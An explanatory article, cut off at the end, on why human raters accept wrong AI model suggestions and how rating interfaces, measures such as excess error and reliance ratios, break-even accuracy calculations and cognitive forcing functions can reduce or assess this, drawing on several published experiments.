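# Rating-interface interventions against over-acceptance of model outputs

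## How raters come to accept wrong model outputs

Raters, the people who judge the outputs of AI models, often see a model's suggestion while they work, such as a proposed label, a finding that a sentence is true, or a list of faults in a piece of code. Many raters accept the suggestion even when it is wrong. Rating-interface interventions are changes to raters' screens, instructions or pay that are meant to reduce this. Most papers call the problem overreliance, but over-acceptance is more exact because it refers only to accepting wrong suggestions.

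### The rating task

In a rating task, a rater answers a question about an item. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic example from Google DeepMind. The item was a single sentence from an answer that Gemini, Google's language model, had written for a user. Raters recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, researched the sentence on the web and marked it accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source.

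Some of these raters also had an assistant, a second model that had already researched the same sentence. It produced search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning about each claim, a verdict (the label it would give) and a confidence score. The interface could show all or part of this. In other tasks, the model may write a critique of the output under review, or it may mark suspected errors in advance, as in the translation ratings studied in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024).

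*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) lists several uses of human ratings in training, including filtering training data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model toward the answers people rate highly. Developers also use ratings to build the answer keys for scoring models and to catch false statements in deployed systems. If a rater accepts a wrong suggestion, training may reward the mistake, or a benchmark may count it as the right answer.

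Removing the model's output from the screen has a drawback, because unassisted raters make many mistakes. In the fact-checking task of Jain and colleagues, they were right 75.1% of the time on average, against 87.7% for the model. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as models become more capable than the people supervising them, so Google DeepMind's plan uses AI to help with oversight.

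### Over-acceptance and under-acceptance

Suppose a sentence says a bridge opened in 1932, and the assistant labels it "accurate" but quotes a page about a different bridge of the same name. A rater who marks the sentence accurate has over-accepted. Under-acceptance is rejecting or ignoring a correct suggestion. For example, the assistant may correctly label a sentence inaccurate, but the rater marks it accurate because they half remember reading the claim somewhere.

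Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) write in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-acceptance is more common than rejection of correct outputs in experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Designers still have to watch for both, since a rater who distrusts everything will never over-accept but will reject every correct suggestion. Some raters who agree with a wrong verdict would have made the same mistake alone, so Jain and colleagues counted over-reliance only where assisted raters did worse than unassisted ones on items the model had got wrong.

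### Why raters follow the model

Raters accept wrong outputs partly because of anchoring, the pull of a first value on later judgments, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In a demonstration that *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences* recounts, random numbers from a wheel of fortune correlated strongly with people's estimates of the proportion of African countries in the United Nations. The usual explanation is that people start from the anchor, adjust until they reach a plausible value, and stop too early. Adjusting takes effort, and *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which mentally depleted participants adjusted less than rested ones. Raters who tire during long batches may do the same.

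A model's verdict differs from a wheel of fortune in that it usually carries some information, so a sensible rater should give it some weight. Anchoring means giving it too much. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put this into a formula for a choice between two labels. Written as odds, it is:

odds of a label = (odds from the item's evidence)^α × (odds from the model's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

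With all three exponents at 1, the rater combines the information as probability theory prescribes. Anchoring means that β, the exponent on the model's verdict, is above 1. Suppose the rater has no prior leaning, the evidence favours "inaccurate" by three to one, and the model's verdict, given its track record, favours "accurate" by two to one. With β at 1, the odds of "accurate" are 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, and the rater correctly picks "inaccurate". With β at 2, the odds become 1/3 × 2² = 4/3, and the rater accepts the wrong verdict.

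The formula describes the error but doesn't explain where the extra weight comes from. One explanation is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast and slow kinds. *Dual Process Theory of Thought and Default Mode Network* describes fast thinking as effortless and associative. Slow thinking takes effort and follows rules. On this account, the rater accepts a plausible verdict through fast thinking, and slow thinking never starts. The theory suggests adding a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts fast thinking at the moment of decision. The theory is influential but not settled. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* reports the objection that intuitive and deliberate judgments may follow the same rules, along with a brain-imaging study that found common networks active in both.

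The other explanation is that raters choose to save effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against the benefit of being right, and often decide that checking isn't worth it. If checking an explanation takes about as long as doing the task from scratch, some people will skip the check. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-acceptance fell when the explanations were easier to check and when correct answers paid more. Solving a maze is very different from rating model outputs, and the AI was not a real model, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that over-acceptance is a fixed habit.

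The two explanations overlap. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing functions as changes in the effort required, and Rastogi and colleagues cite work that treats stopping early when adjusting from an anchor as a reasonable trade of accuracy for time. But the explanations suggest different designs. If raters never start thinking analytically, a pause or a prompt might be enough to make them start. A rater who has decided that checking isn't worth the effort will wait out the pause and then accept the verdict, so for that rater checking has to take less effort or a correct answer has to be worth more.

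### An experiment with suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the fullest test of how model suggestions affect ordinary labelling work. The pre-registered experiment collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 Prolific raters. They labelled quotes from recorded community conversations, 200 from New York about the pandemic and the speakers' vaccine decisions, and 200 from Boston about local issues before the 2021 mayoral election. Five raters labelled each quote, ticking every theme that applied from a list of 20 for New York or 41 for Boston.

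A control group of New York raters saw no suggestions. Each of the others saw labels from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the same line with a statement that the tags came from AI, or labels already highlighted in the answer form. The researchers then repeated the plain-text version twice, once with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and once with labels from GPT-4 on the Boston quotes.

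To measure how much the suggestions influenced people, Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of the model's labels for a quote that the human crowd had also given. They counted a label as the crowd's if at least three of the five raters chose it, then repeated the calculation with stricter thresholds. The New York results are below.

| Raters who had to agree | No suggestions (compared with GPT-4's labels) | Saw GPT-4's labels | Saw Llama's labels |
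|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the labels. Pre-highlighting raised unanimity the most, from 8% to 38%. Telling raters that the tags came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found the tags.

Unassisted raters found "basing decisions on data" as a motive in 4 of the 200 quotes, which made it the rarest motive in its group. When raters could see GPT-4's suggestions, they found it in 19, a large enough shift to change what a reader would conclude from the data.

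Showing raters a model's suggestions also raised the model's measured score. The researchers scored each model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. Against the labels of unassisted raters, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44. Against the labels of raters who had seen the same model's suggestions, both averaged 0.79. Neither model had improved; the raters' labels had become more like the models'. Validating a model by having people review its labels carries the same risk. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), for example, two raters checked a model's emotion labels with those labels in view, and agreement between raters and model was between 70% and 80%. The team tried a blind version, with the model's labels removed, then went back to showing them for a further 160 texts. Agreement figures collected this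 way don't show whether the model was accurate or the raters simply went along with it.

The suggestions did not save time. Unassisted raters of the New York quotes took 54.3 seconds per item. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions took from 66.2 seconds (when the labels were pre-highlighted) to 78.8 seconds (when the text named AI as the source). Some of the difference is probably because assisted raters also had to answer a question about how accurate and helpful the suggestions were. Even so, these times do not support the common assumption that reviewing a model's labels is quicker than labelling.

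However, in all the New York conditions with suggestions, raters reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task than the control group did. Schroeder and colleagues had also mixed in questions to test whether raters understood the task. Raters failed 11.6% of these across all conditions, with no significant change when suggestions were present. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers had picked those questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answer in an earlier trial. A rater who was not reading would fail them, but one who read the quote and then deferred to the model on close calls would probably pass.

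The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. The task is subjective and several answers can be defensible, so a shift toward the model is not by itself an error, and some of it may be an improvement. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, raters working through large batches rarely chose a wrong label but often missed right ones. For many labels they found only about half of the correct instances, and the model found several that they had missed. Those figures come from a subset of items chosen for disagreement, so they exaggerate how much raters miss in general. A New York rater who ticked "basing decisions on data" after seeing the suggestion may have deferred to GPT-4, or may have noticed something on a second look.

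### When the right answer is known

Items with reliable answers remove this ambiguity. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 Prolific raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, conversations in which a model might be lying, and action plans that might be unsafe. They chose hard items, and Anthropic's Sonnet by itself was right on only 65.3% of them. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Others saw the task split into smaller questions, some already answered by Google's Gemini. The researchers report the share for only one dataset, where Gemini had answered most of these questions.

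Model help barely changed raters' overall accuracy. The majority answer of three raters was right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But on items that the helping model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. On items the models got right, it rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points respectively. Raters also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans, 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help compared with 89.7% without.

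Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions and do not establish that the assistance caused the drop. They also sorted items by the answer each model gave on its own, which was not always the advice the rater saw. The pattern is still what over-acceptance would produce, but anchoring on a single verdict does not seem to explain all of it. Raters who picked from the list saw the three candidates in random order, with no sign of which was the model's top choice. When that choice was wrong and another candidate was right, these raters chose the right one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another. The wrong answer may have come with a better argument, or the same features of the item may have misled both the model and the rater.

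Some studies find raters less easily led. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student raters corrected many wrong suggestions. Zouhar and colleagues found little automation bias among people rating translations with suspected errors already marked, perhaps because raters could immediately check a marked phrase against the original sentence. That would fit the effort-saving account. The marks also cut the time per error from 71 to 31 seconds. However, experience with the tool can make raters more trusting. *The LLM Effect* (Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes two raters who questioned the model's labels at first but grew more comfortable with them over time. This is a sample of only two, but a short pilot would miss such a change.

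### Where a designer can act

The earliest point to intervene is before the rater sees the model's verdict. *WhoSaidIt* had raters record their own judgment before seeing the model's labels, out of concern that the labels would anchor them. A designer can also delay the verdict for a set time.

Raters were more unanimous when GPT-4's labels appeared as highlighted boxes than when the same labels appeared as a line of text. A more drastic option than changing the format is to show the model's evidence without its verdict.

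The interface designer controls how much effort it takes to accept a model's output. If agreeing takes no clicks and disagreeing takes several, the interface favours acceptance before the rater has read anything. The designer can make both choices take equal effort, or make accepting harder, for example by requiring raters to check the source first.

The remaining measures apply to a whole batch of items. Gold items, whose correct answers the designer already knows, show which raters are checking outputs and which are approving them without checking. Designers can pay raters for the errors they catch instead of the number of items they finish, and can also put raters' reputation at stake by telling them they may have to justify their answers. Schroeder and colleagues did not test pay, but asked whether raters under a different pay scheme would approve suggestions faster than theirs did. If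 raters accept suggestions to save effort, paying them per item should make them approve faster.

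## Measuring over-acceptance before changing the interface

If designers add a delay or a compulsory check without first measuring how raters behave, they will not know whether the change helped. Total accuracy is not enough to show this, because the same change can help raters catch the model's errors and also make them reject more of its correct verdicts.

### The procedure

Experts first determine the correct answers for a few hundred items from the real task. The model then labels the same items, which shows its accuracy (p) and which items it gets wrong.

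Next, the designer randomly divides raters into groups. One group judges the items with no model output, which gives the unassisted baseline. Another uses the existing interface, and each modified interface gets its own group. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also holds that researchers have to compare joint decisions with decisions people made without the AI's influence. All the groups should work during the same period because raters improve with practice. Jain and colleagues ran a new baseline alongside their assistance experiments partly for that reason. An outdated baseline would understate what the current raters can do alone, and therefore the harm from wrong suggestions.

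The last step is to score items with wrong suggestions separately from items with right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant change. The overall gain came from cases where the advice was right. A designer who looked only at the total might have concluded that explanations helped people catch errors.

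### Planting wrong suggestions

The model's own mistakes are the best test items because raters will see similar ones in real work. An accurate model makes few mistakes, so a designer may have to add planted-error items, in which a wrong suggestion replaces the model's own. These items can also identify raters who approve everything, but here they are used to test the interface.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planted errors to test whether people rely more on a language model that is personalised to them. Over five days, 992 Prolific participants asked a model for advice about relationships. One group's model had summaries of their earlier conversations, another group's had a profile based on a survey, and a control group's had neither. On the last day, everyone listed alternative uses for a paperclip and could copy from 20 ready-made AI suggestions. Ten were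 plausible, such as resetting a router, and the researchers classed the other ten as impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. Participants expected 10 cents for each plausible use, up to 20 uses, and a further $2 if all 20 were plausible. The researchers measured over-acceptance by counting the impossible suggestions each participant submitted.

Neither personalised group submitted significantly more impossible suggestions than the control group. The group whose model remembered earlier conversations submitted more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion per person, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. If the researchers had counted all copied suggestions together, they might have mistaken this increase for over-acceptance.

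The task has weaknesses that a designer of planted errors should avoid. One "impossible" use was as a replacement compass needle, but a magnetised paperclip can do that job, so a participant who accepted it made no mistake. Under the pay rule, a participant who did not expect to reach 20 plausible uses lost nothing by adding a doubtful one. Slicing bread with a paperclip is also a much more obvious error than most that raters will meet, so people who reject it may still accept a subtle one. In a rating task, people who have not seen the planted answer should first judge the item for themselves, to confirm that the answer is wrong but not absurd.

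### Agreement and excess error

The simplest measure of over-acceptance is the share of wrong suggestions that raters accept. The matching measure of under-acceptance is the share of correct suggestions they reject.

A single agreement rate over all items is much less useful, because the same rate can occur with very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. They are 100% accurate if they reject only its wrong recommendations, but 33.3% accurate if they reject only right ones. Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, likewise conclude that researchers have to distinguish how much people rely on an AI from how good their decisions are.

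Researchers do not always report both over-reliance and under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported over-reliance as a separate measure, but only eight reported under-reliance. Twenty also used questionnaires, commonly about confidence or trust. The reviewers warn that a person can express high trust in a system without being able to tell its good advice from bad.

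A stricter measure than the share of wrong suggestions accepted leaves out the errors raters would have made unaided:

excess error = error rate with the wrong suggestion in view − unassisted error rate on the same items

The correction can be large. In the study by Shi and colleagues, on items that Sonnet got wrong, the majority answer of raters who had its help was wrong 79.4% of the time, but only 16.1 percentage points of that was excess error. Most of the failures would probably have happened without Sonnet's help, and changing how the interface presents suggestions could not prevent those.

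Excess error measures the net effect of wrong suggestions, which may mislead some raters and prompt others to look more closely and get the item right. It counts every error, whereas agreement counts only errors that match the model's, so the two measures can differ when there are more than two labels. Once the baseline exists, reporting both requires no extra data.

### Two ratios for changed answers

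Comparing groups shows how much a suggestion changes accuracy on average, but it can't show which raters changed their minds. For that, each rater has to answer, see the suggestion and answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios for this design:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right.
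- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1 and use only cases where the rater's first answer differs from the model's. If both initially answer "accurate" and the rater keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether the model had any influence. The table compares the ratios with the older method of scoring only the final answer.

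| First answer | AI's suggestion | Final answer | Scored by final answer alone | Effect on the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Raises RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-acceptance | Lowers RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Raises RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-acceptance | Lowers RSR |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-acceptance | None |
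| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | None |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | None |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-acceptance | None |

Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in a study of 199 Prolific participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. It was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Among participants who saw only its predictions, RSR was 71.9% and RAIR was 29.6%. They mostly resisted bad advice but ignored about 70% of the good advice that would have corrected them. Highlighting the words behind each prediction raised RAIR to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant increase, and left RSR about the same at 69.5%.

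In other studies, one ratio improved while the other declined. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations using examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an image-classification experiment with 126 participants, explanations shown with confidence scores had the opposite effect. People resisted more of the wrong advice but accepted less of the correct advice. A designer who tracked only over-acceptance would count the second result as a success.

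Both ratios require raters to answer before seeing the suggestion, which is an intervention a designer might want to test. Raters who have committed to an answer may treat the suggestion differently from raters who see it at once. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected a first answer, so most published figures describe an interface that already includes this step. For an existing interface that shows the suggestion immediately, it is safer to measure excess error against a separate unassisted group. The ratios are useful afterwards for finding out whether the problem is that raters give up right answers or keep wrong ones.

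### Break-even accuracy

Because friction often lowers both kinds of acceptance, a designer needs to know when the trade is worth making. Let G be the gain in accuracy on wrong-suggestion items and L the loss on right-suggestion items. Wrong suggestions make up a share 1 − p of the work and right ones a share p, so:

change in total accuracy = (1 − p)G − pL

Total accuracy therefore rises only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. Adding pG to both sides gives G > p(G + L), or:

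p < G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. If the model is right more often than this, the intervention makes the ratings worse overall.

In an invented example with two possible labels, the model is right 80% of the time and the designer adds a required check.

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong-suggestion items | 30% | 48% |
| Accuracy on right-suggestion items | 92% | 86% |
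| Total accuracy | 79.6% | 78.4% |

With only two labels, a rater who mislabels an item with a wrong suggestion has accepted that suggestion, so over-acceptance fell from 70% to 52%. Total accuracy also fell, by 1.2 points. Accuracy rose 18 points on the fifth of items with wrong suggestions, which added 3.6 points to the total, but it fell 6 points on the four-fifths with correct suggestions, which subtracted 4.8. The gain and loss would cancel out if the model's accuracy were 18 / (18 + 6) = 75%. This model is 80% accurate, so the loss is larger.

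The invented raters got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Before the check, they accepted 92% of right suggestions and 70% of wrong ones, a gap of 22 points. Afterwards, the gap was 34 points. But they also became more likely to reject any suggestion, which is harmful when four out of five are right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of loss: failing to tell good advice from bad, and relying on advice at the wrong overall rate. After the check, these raters lost less from the first but more from the second.

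Comparing both totals with the model's own accuracy of 80% shows that the model alone beats the raters, with or without the check. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when people with AI advice outperform both unassisted people and the AI alone, so neither version of this interface would meet that standard.

Break-even accuracy depends on which items receive the check. If the model is right on only 60% of the items where it reports low confidence, and G and L are the same there as elsewhere, the check would raise accuracy on those items by 3.6 points. The designer could apply the check only to those items. A check that helped with last year's model can lower accuracy after an upgrade because p, the model's accuracy, has risen.

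Some experimental evidence suggests that the best design depends on the model's accuracy. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI acting as a recommender, an analyst or a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. The analyst role reduced both, but only when the AI performed badly.

The p in the formula has to be the model's accuracy in real work, which may be very different from the share of right suggestions in a test. In the hotel-review experiment, half the advice was wrong, although that classifier is wrong only 14% of the time in general. Participants who saw no explanations were right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it, so the advice seemed to do slight harm. If their first answers were equally accurate whether the advice was right or wrong, the two ratios imply final accuracy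 of about 69% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. Weighting these by 86% and 14% gives roughly 65%, about nine points better than no advice. This is a rough estimate, since people might treat advice differently if it were wrong less often. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) also showed participants good and bad advice equally often, and it warns against reading its accuracy figures as realistic.

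### When one error costs more

So far an accepted error and a rejected truth have counted the same. In many rating tasks they don't. Approving an unsafe action plan may do far more damage than sending a safe one back for another look. If an accepted error costs k times as much as a rejected truth, the intervention is worthwhile when (1 − p)kG is greater than pL, and break-even accuracy becomes:

kG / (kG + L)

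With k = 3, the invented check has a break-even accuracy of 54 / (54 + 6) = 0.90, so it is worth using with a model that is right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, any k above about 1.33 would justify the check. If rejecting a correct output is the worse mistake, for instance because good training examples are scarce, k is below 1 and the check is harder to justify. The designer should choose k before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick a value that makes a favoured design look good.

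### How many ratings to collect

Over-acceptance shows up only on wrong-suggestion items, so they determine how large the test must be. Suppose raters now accept 50% of wrong suggestions and the designer hopes to reduce this to 35%. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size with a test at the 5% significance level. For two rates a and b, the standard formula is:

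judgments per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Detecting a drop in over-acceptance from 50% to 35% takes about 170 judgments of wrong suggestions for each version of the interface. If the model is right 80% of the time, each version needs about 850 ratings, because only one suggestion in five is wrong. At 95% accuracy, it would need 3,400. Planting errors reduces the number of ratings needed, but raters who notice that the model is often wrong may become more suspicious than they would be in normal work.

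The formula also assumes every judgment is independent, which is not true when one person contributes several. A rater who accepts one wrong suggestion is probably more likely to accept the next. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of wrong-suggestion judgments per rater and r is how strongly one rater's judgments resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If each rater judges 40 items, eight of them with wrong suggestions, and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7. The designer then needs about 290 wrong-suggestion judgments and 1,450 ratings per arm. Recruiting more raters and giving each fewer items reduces both totals.

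The two ratios require still more data because each uses only some of the items. RSR, for example, leaves out every wrong-suggestion item on which the rater's first answer was also wrong. If that happens half the time, the designer has to collect twice as many wrong-suggestion items. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty, as in the study of example-based explanations, where the estimated increase in RAIR ranged from 0.3% to 32.9%.

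A change in total accuracy is much harder to detect than a drop in over-acceptance. In the invented example, the two totals differ by only 1.2 points, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than 10,000 ratings per arm. With 850 ratings per arm, the estimated break-even accuracy would be 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.90 even if all the ratings were independent. The designer could be fairly confident that the check would help with a model that is right half the time, but could not tell whether it would help or harm with one that is right 80% of the time.

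## Making the rater wait, ask or check before accepting

Cognitive forcing functions came to AI interfaces from medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) summarises evidence that many diagnostic errors come from biased reasoning or from putting the facts together badly, even when the doctor has the necessary knowledge. One remedy is to teach doctors about these biases in advance. Another is a forcing function, which acts while the doctor is deciding. It may be a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" in which the doctor pauses before settling on a diagnosis, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. According to studies the paper cites, such steps improve diagnoses more than teaching does.

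A doctor who takes a time-out reconsiders their own idea. A rater who sees a model's verdict immediately may not have an idea of their own to compare it with. But the designer of a rating interface can decide when the verdict appears, and Buçinca and colleagues used this in three designs:

- **Wait:** the AI's suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. Until then, a message said that the AI was processing the image.
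- **On request:** the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** the participant answered, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.

The researchers expected people to form a guess during the wait and then compare it with the AI's explanation. They thought people who had asked for a suggestion would study it more closely, and people who had already answered would want to know why the AI disagreed. The button was also meant to reduce the resistance people sometimes feel to advice they did not ask for. That resistance is one cause of under-acceptance, so the button might affect both kinds of error.

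### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the designs on 199 US adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing had a 10% chance of getting the first right and about a 1% chance of getting both right.

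The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It identified the main carbohydrate source on 75% of items. On the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful participant could notice that one was missing.

Each participant completed two blocks of 12 scored items, with a different interface in each block. Each interface had one of the forcing designs, one of two explanation designs, or no AI. Both explanation designs showed the suggestion immediately, along with the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. One also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain.

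The table combines the three forcing designs and the two explanation designs. For the group without AI, "AI wrong" refers to the same items, shown without a suggestion. Rows marked "calculated" are estimates from the published averages.

| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the carbohydrate source, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
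| Found the carbohydrate source, all items | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Both choices right, AI right (calculated) | 17% | 46% | 41% |
| Both choices right, all items | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, participants using the forcing designs found the carbohydrate source more than three times as often as those given explanations. Agreement with the AI's wrong choice fell from 64% to 48%. The share of other wrong answers hardly changed (27% and 26%), so people who stopped following the AI mostly seem to have found the right ingredient.

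Even so, people with no AI did much better on these items. Compared with them, error was 41 points higher with explanations and 22 points higher with forcing, so the forcing designs removed a little under half of the harm from wrong suggestions.

### The cost when the AI was right

Across all items, participants found the carbohydrate source 56% of the time with explanations and 57% with forcing, which is not a significant difference. Because forcing helped so much on the quarter of items where the AI was wrong, accuracy must have fallen on the other three-quarters. Those figures follow from the totals:

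explanations: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. The break-even accuracy is 19 / (19 + 5), or about 0.79. If the gain and loss stayed the same with a model that is right 90% of the time, forcing would lower total accuracy by 2.6 points.

This break-even accuracy is a rough estimate because the published averages are rounded, and rounding alone could put it anywhere from 0.75 to 0.84. The one-point difference between the totals may also be due to chance.

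The choice of measure matters even more. When an answer counts as correct only if both choices are right, forcing raised accuracy on wrong-suggestion items by only 6 points, and total accuracy was 33% with forcing and 35% with explanations. That difference is not significant either, but the same calculation puts the break-even accuracy at about 0.56, so designers should not treat 0.79 as a general property of forcing functions.

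The experiment's three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so we cannot tell which works best. The experiment is also a limited guide to rating work because the AI's mistakes were visible in the photograph, whereas a rater checking a factual claim may have to search the web. A pause is less likely to help when the rater cannot find the error by looking harder at the screen.

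The participants also had little financial reason to be careful. They received $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and only the top performer in each recruitment batch received a $3 bonus. The researchers excluded 49 people who tried to remove ingredients that were not on the plate in more than 55% of questions. A real pool of raters may include such people, and the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to forcing.

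### Whether people disliked the forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which the designs that reduced over-acceptance most received the worst ratings. Later papers often repeat this, but the direct comparison between forcing and explanations only partly supports it. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 against 2.64), but their ratings did not differ significantly for preference (3.62 against 3.78), trust (3.72 against 3.91) or task difficulty (2.84 against 2.86).

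The evidence for the trade-off is correlational. Higher trust and stronger preference correlated with lower accuracy on items where the AI's suggestion was wrong, and higher difficulty ratings correlated with more success at finding the carbohydrate source on those items. These correlations could arise simply because people who trust the AI accept more of its mistakes, whichever interface they use, so they do not establish that an interface has to be unpleasant to be effective.

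### Need for Cognition

The researchers also tested whether forcing helped some people more than others. They used four questions to measure Need for Cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median score. The results for items with wrong suggestions are below, with explanations first and forcing second.

| | High Need for Cognition | Low Need for Cognition |
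|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Agreed with the AI's wrong source | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% (not significant) |
| Both choices right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% (not significant) |

The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already enjoy thinking hard, and could widen the gap between them and others. The results for getting both choices right fit that conclusion, but both halves of the sample became much better at finding the carbohydrate source, by 21 and 17 points. The researchers tested each half separately, and a significant gain in only one half does not show that the two gains differ.

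People high in Need for Cognition also liked forcing less. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their preference from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other half's ratings did not change significantly. A designer who asks the most engaged raters for feedback might therefore hear complaints about a step that is improving their work.

### What a timer does by itself

The meal experiment combined three designs, so it provides little evidence about delay alone. Buçinca and colleagues included the wait partly because earlier research had found that delaying a recommendation could improve outcomes. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a 2019 paper by Park, Barber, Kirlik and Karahalios with a related claim in its title: *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. But a rater also needs to judge individual verdicts, and knowing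 that a model is right four times out of five doesn't show which ones to reject.

A timer could help raters who stop thinking early to save time. If they can't move on until it ends, thinking during the wait takes no extra time. Raters who want to save effort can still wait without thinking.

A timer that runs before the model's verdict appears gives raters time to form their own view first. If the verdict appears immediately and the timer only locks the "accept" button, raters spend the wait looking at the model's answer, which can anchor their own. The meal experiment tested only the delayed verdict.

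Research on ordinary computer delays gives reasons for caution about making raters wait. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reviews experiments in which slower web pages reduced users' performance and worsened their attitudes. It also cites an earlier review that found long and variable delays slow people down and frustrate them. Most of this research concerns delays that users have no reason to want, so a rater who understands the purpose of a wait may react differently.

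A delay can also change what people think of the answer. People rate a poem or painting more highly when they believe it took longer to make. *Worth the Wait?* cites evidence that people interpret an algorithm's slowness as effort but give it no credit, because they assume that prediction is easy for a machine. Raters may not make the same assumption about a language model that seems to be researching a difficult claim. A message such as "AI is processing" could then make a wrong verdict more convincing, while an instruction to read the item does not carry that risk.

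### Questions about AI-written plans

Forcing functions for language models must work on outputs that are longer and less uniform than a choice of ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 Prolific participants, who reviewed plans and drafts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. For example, one plan left out an essential step and another included irrelevant steps.

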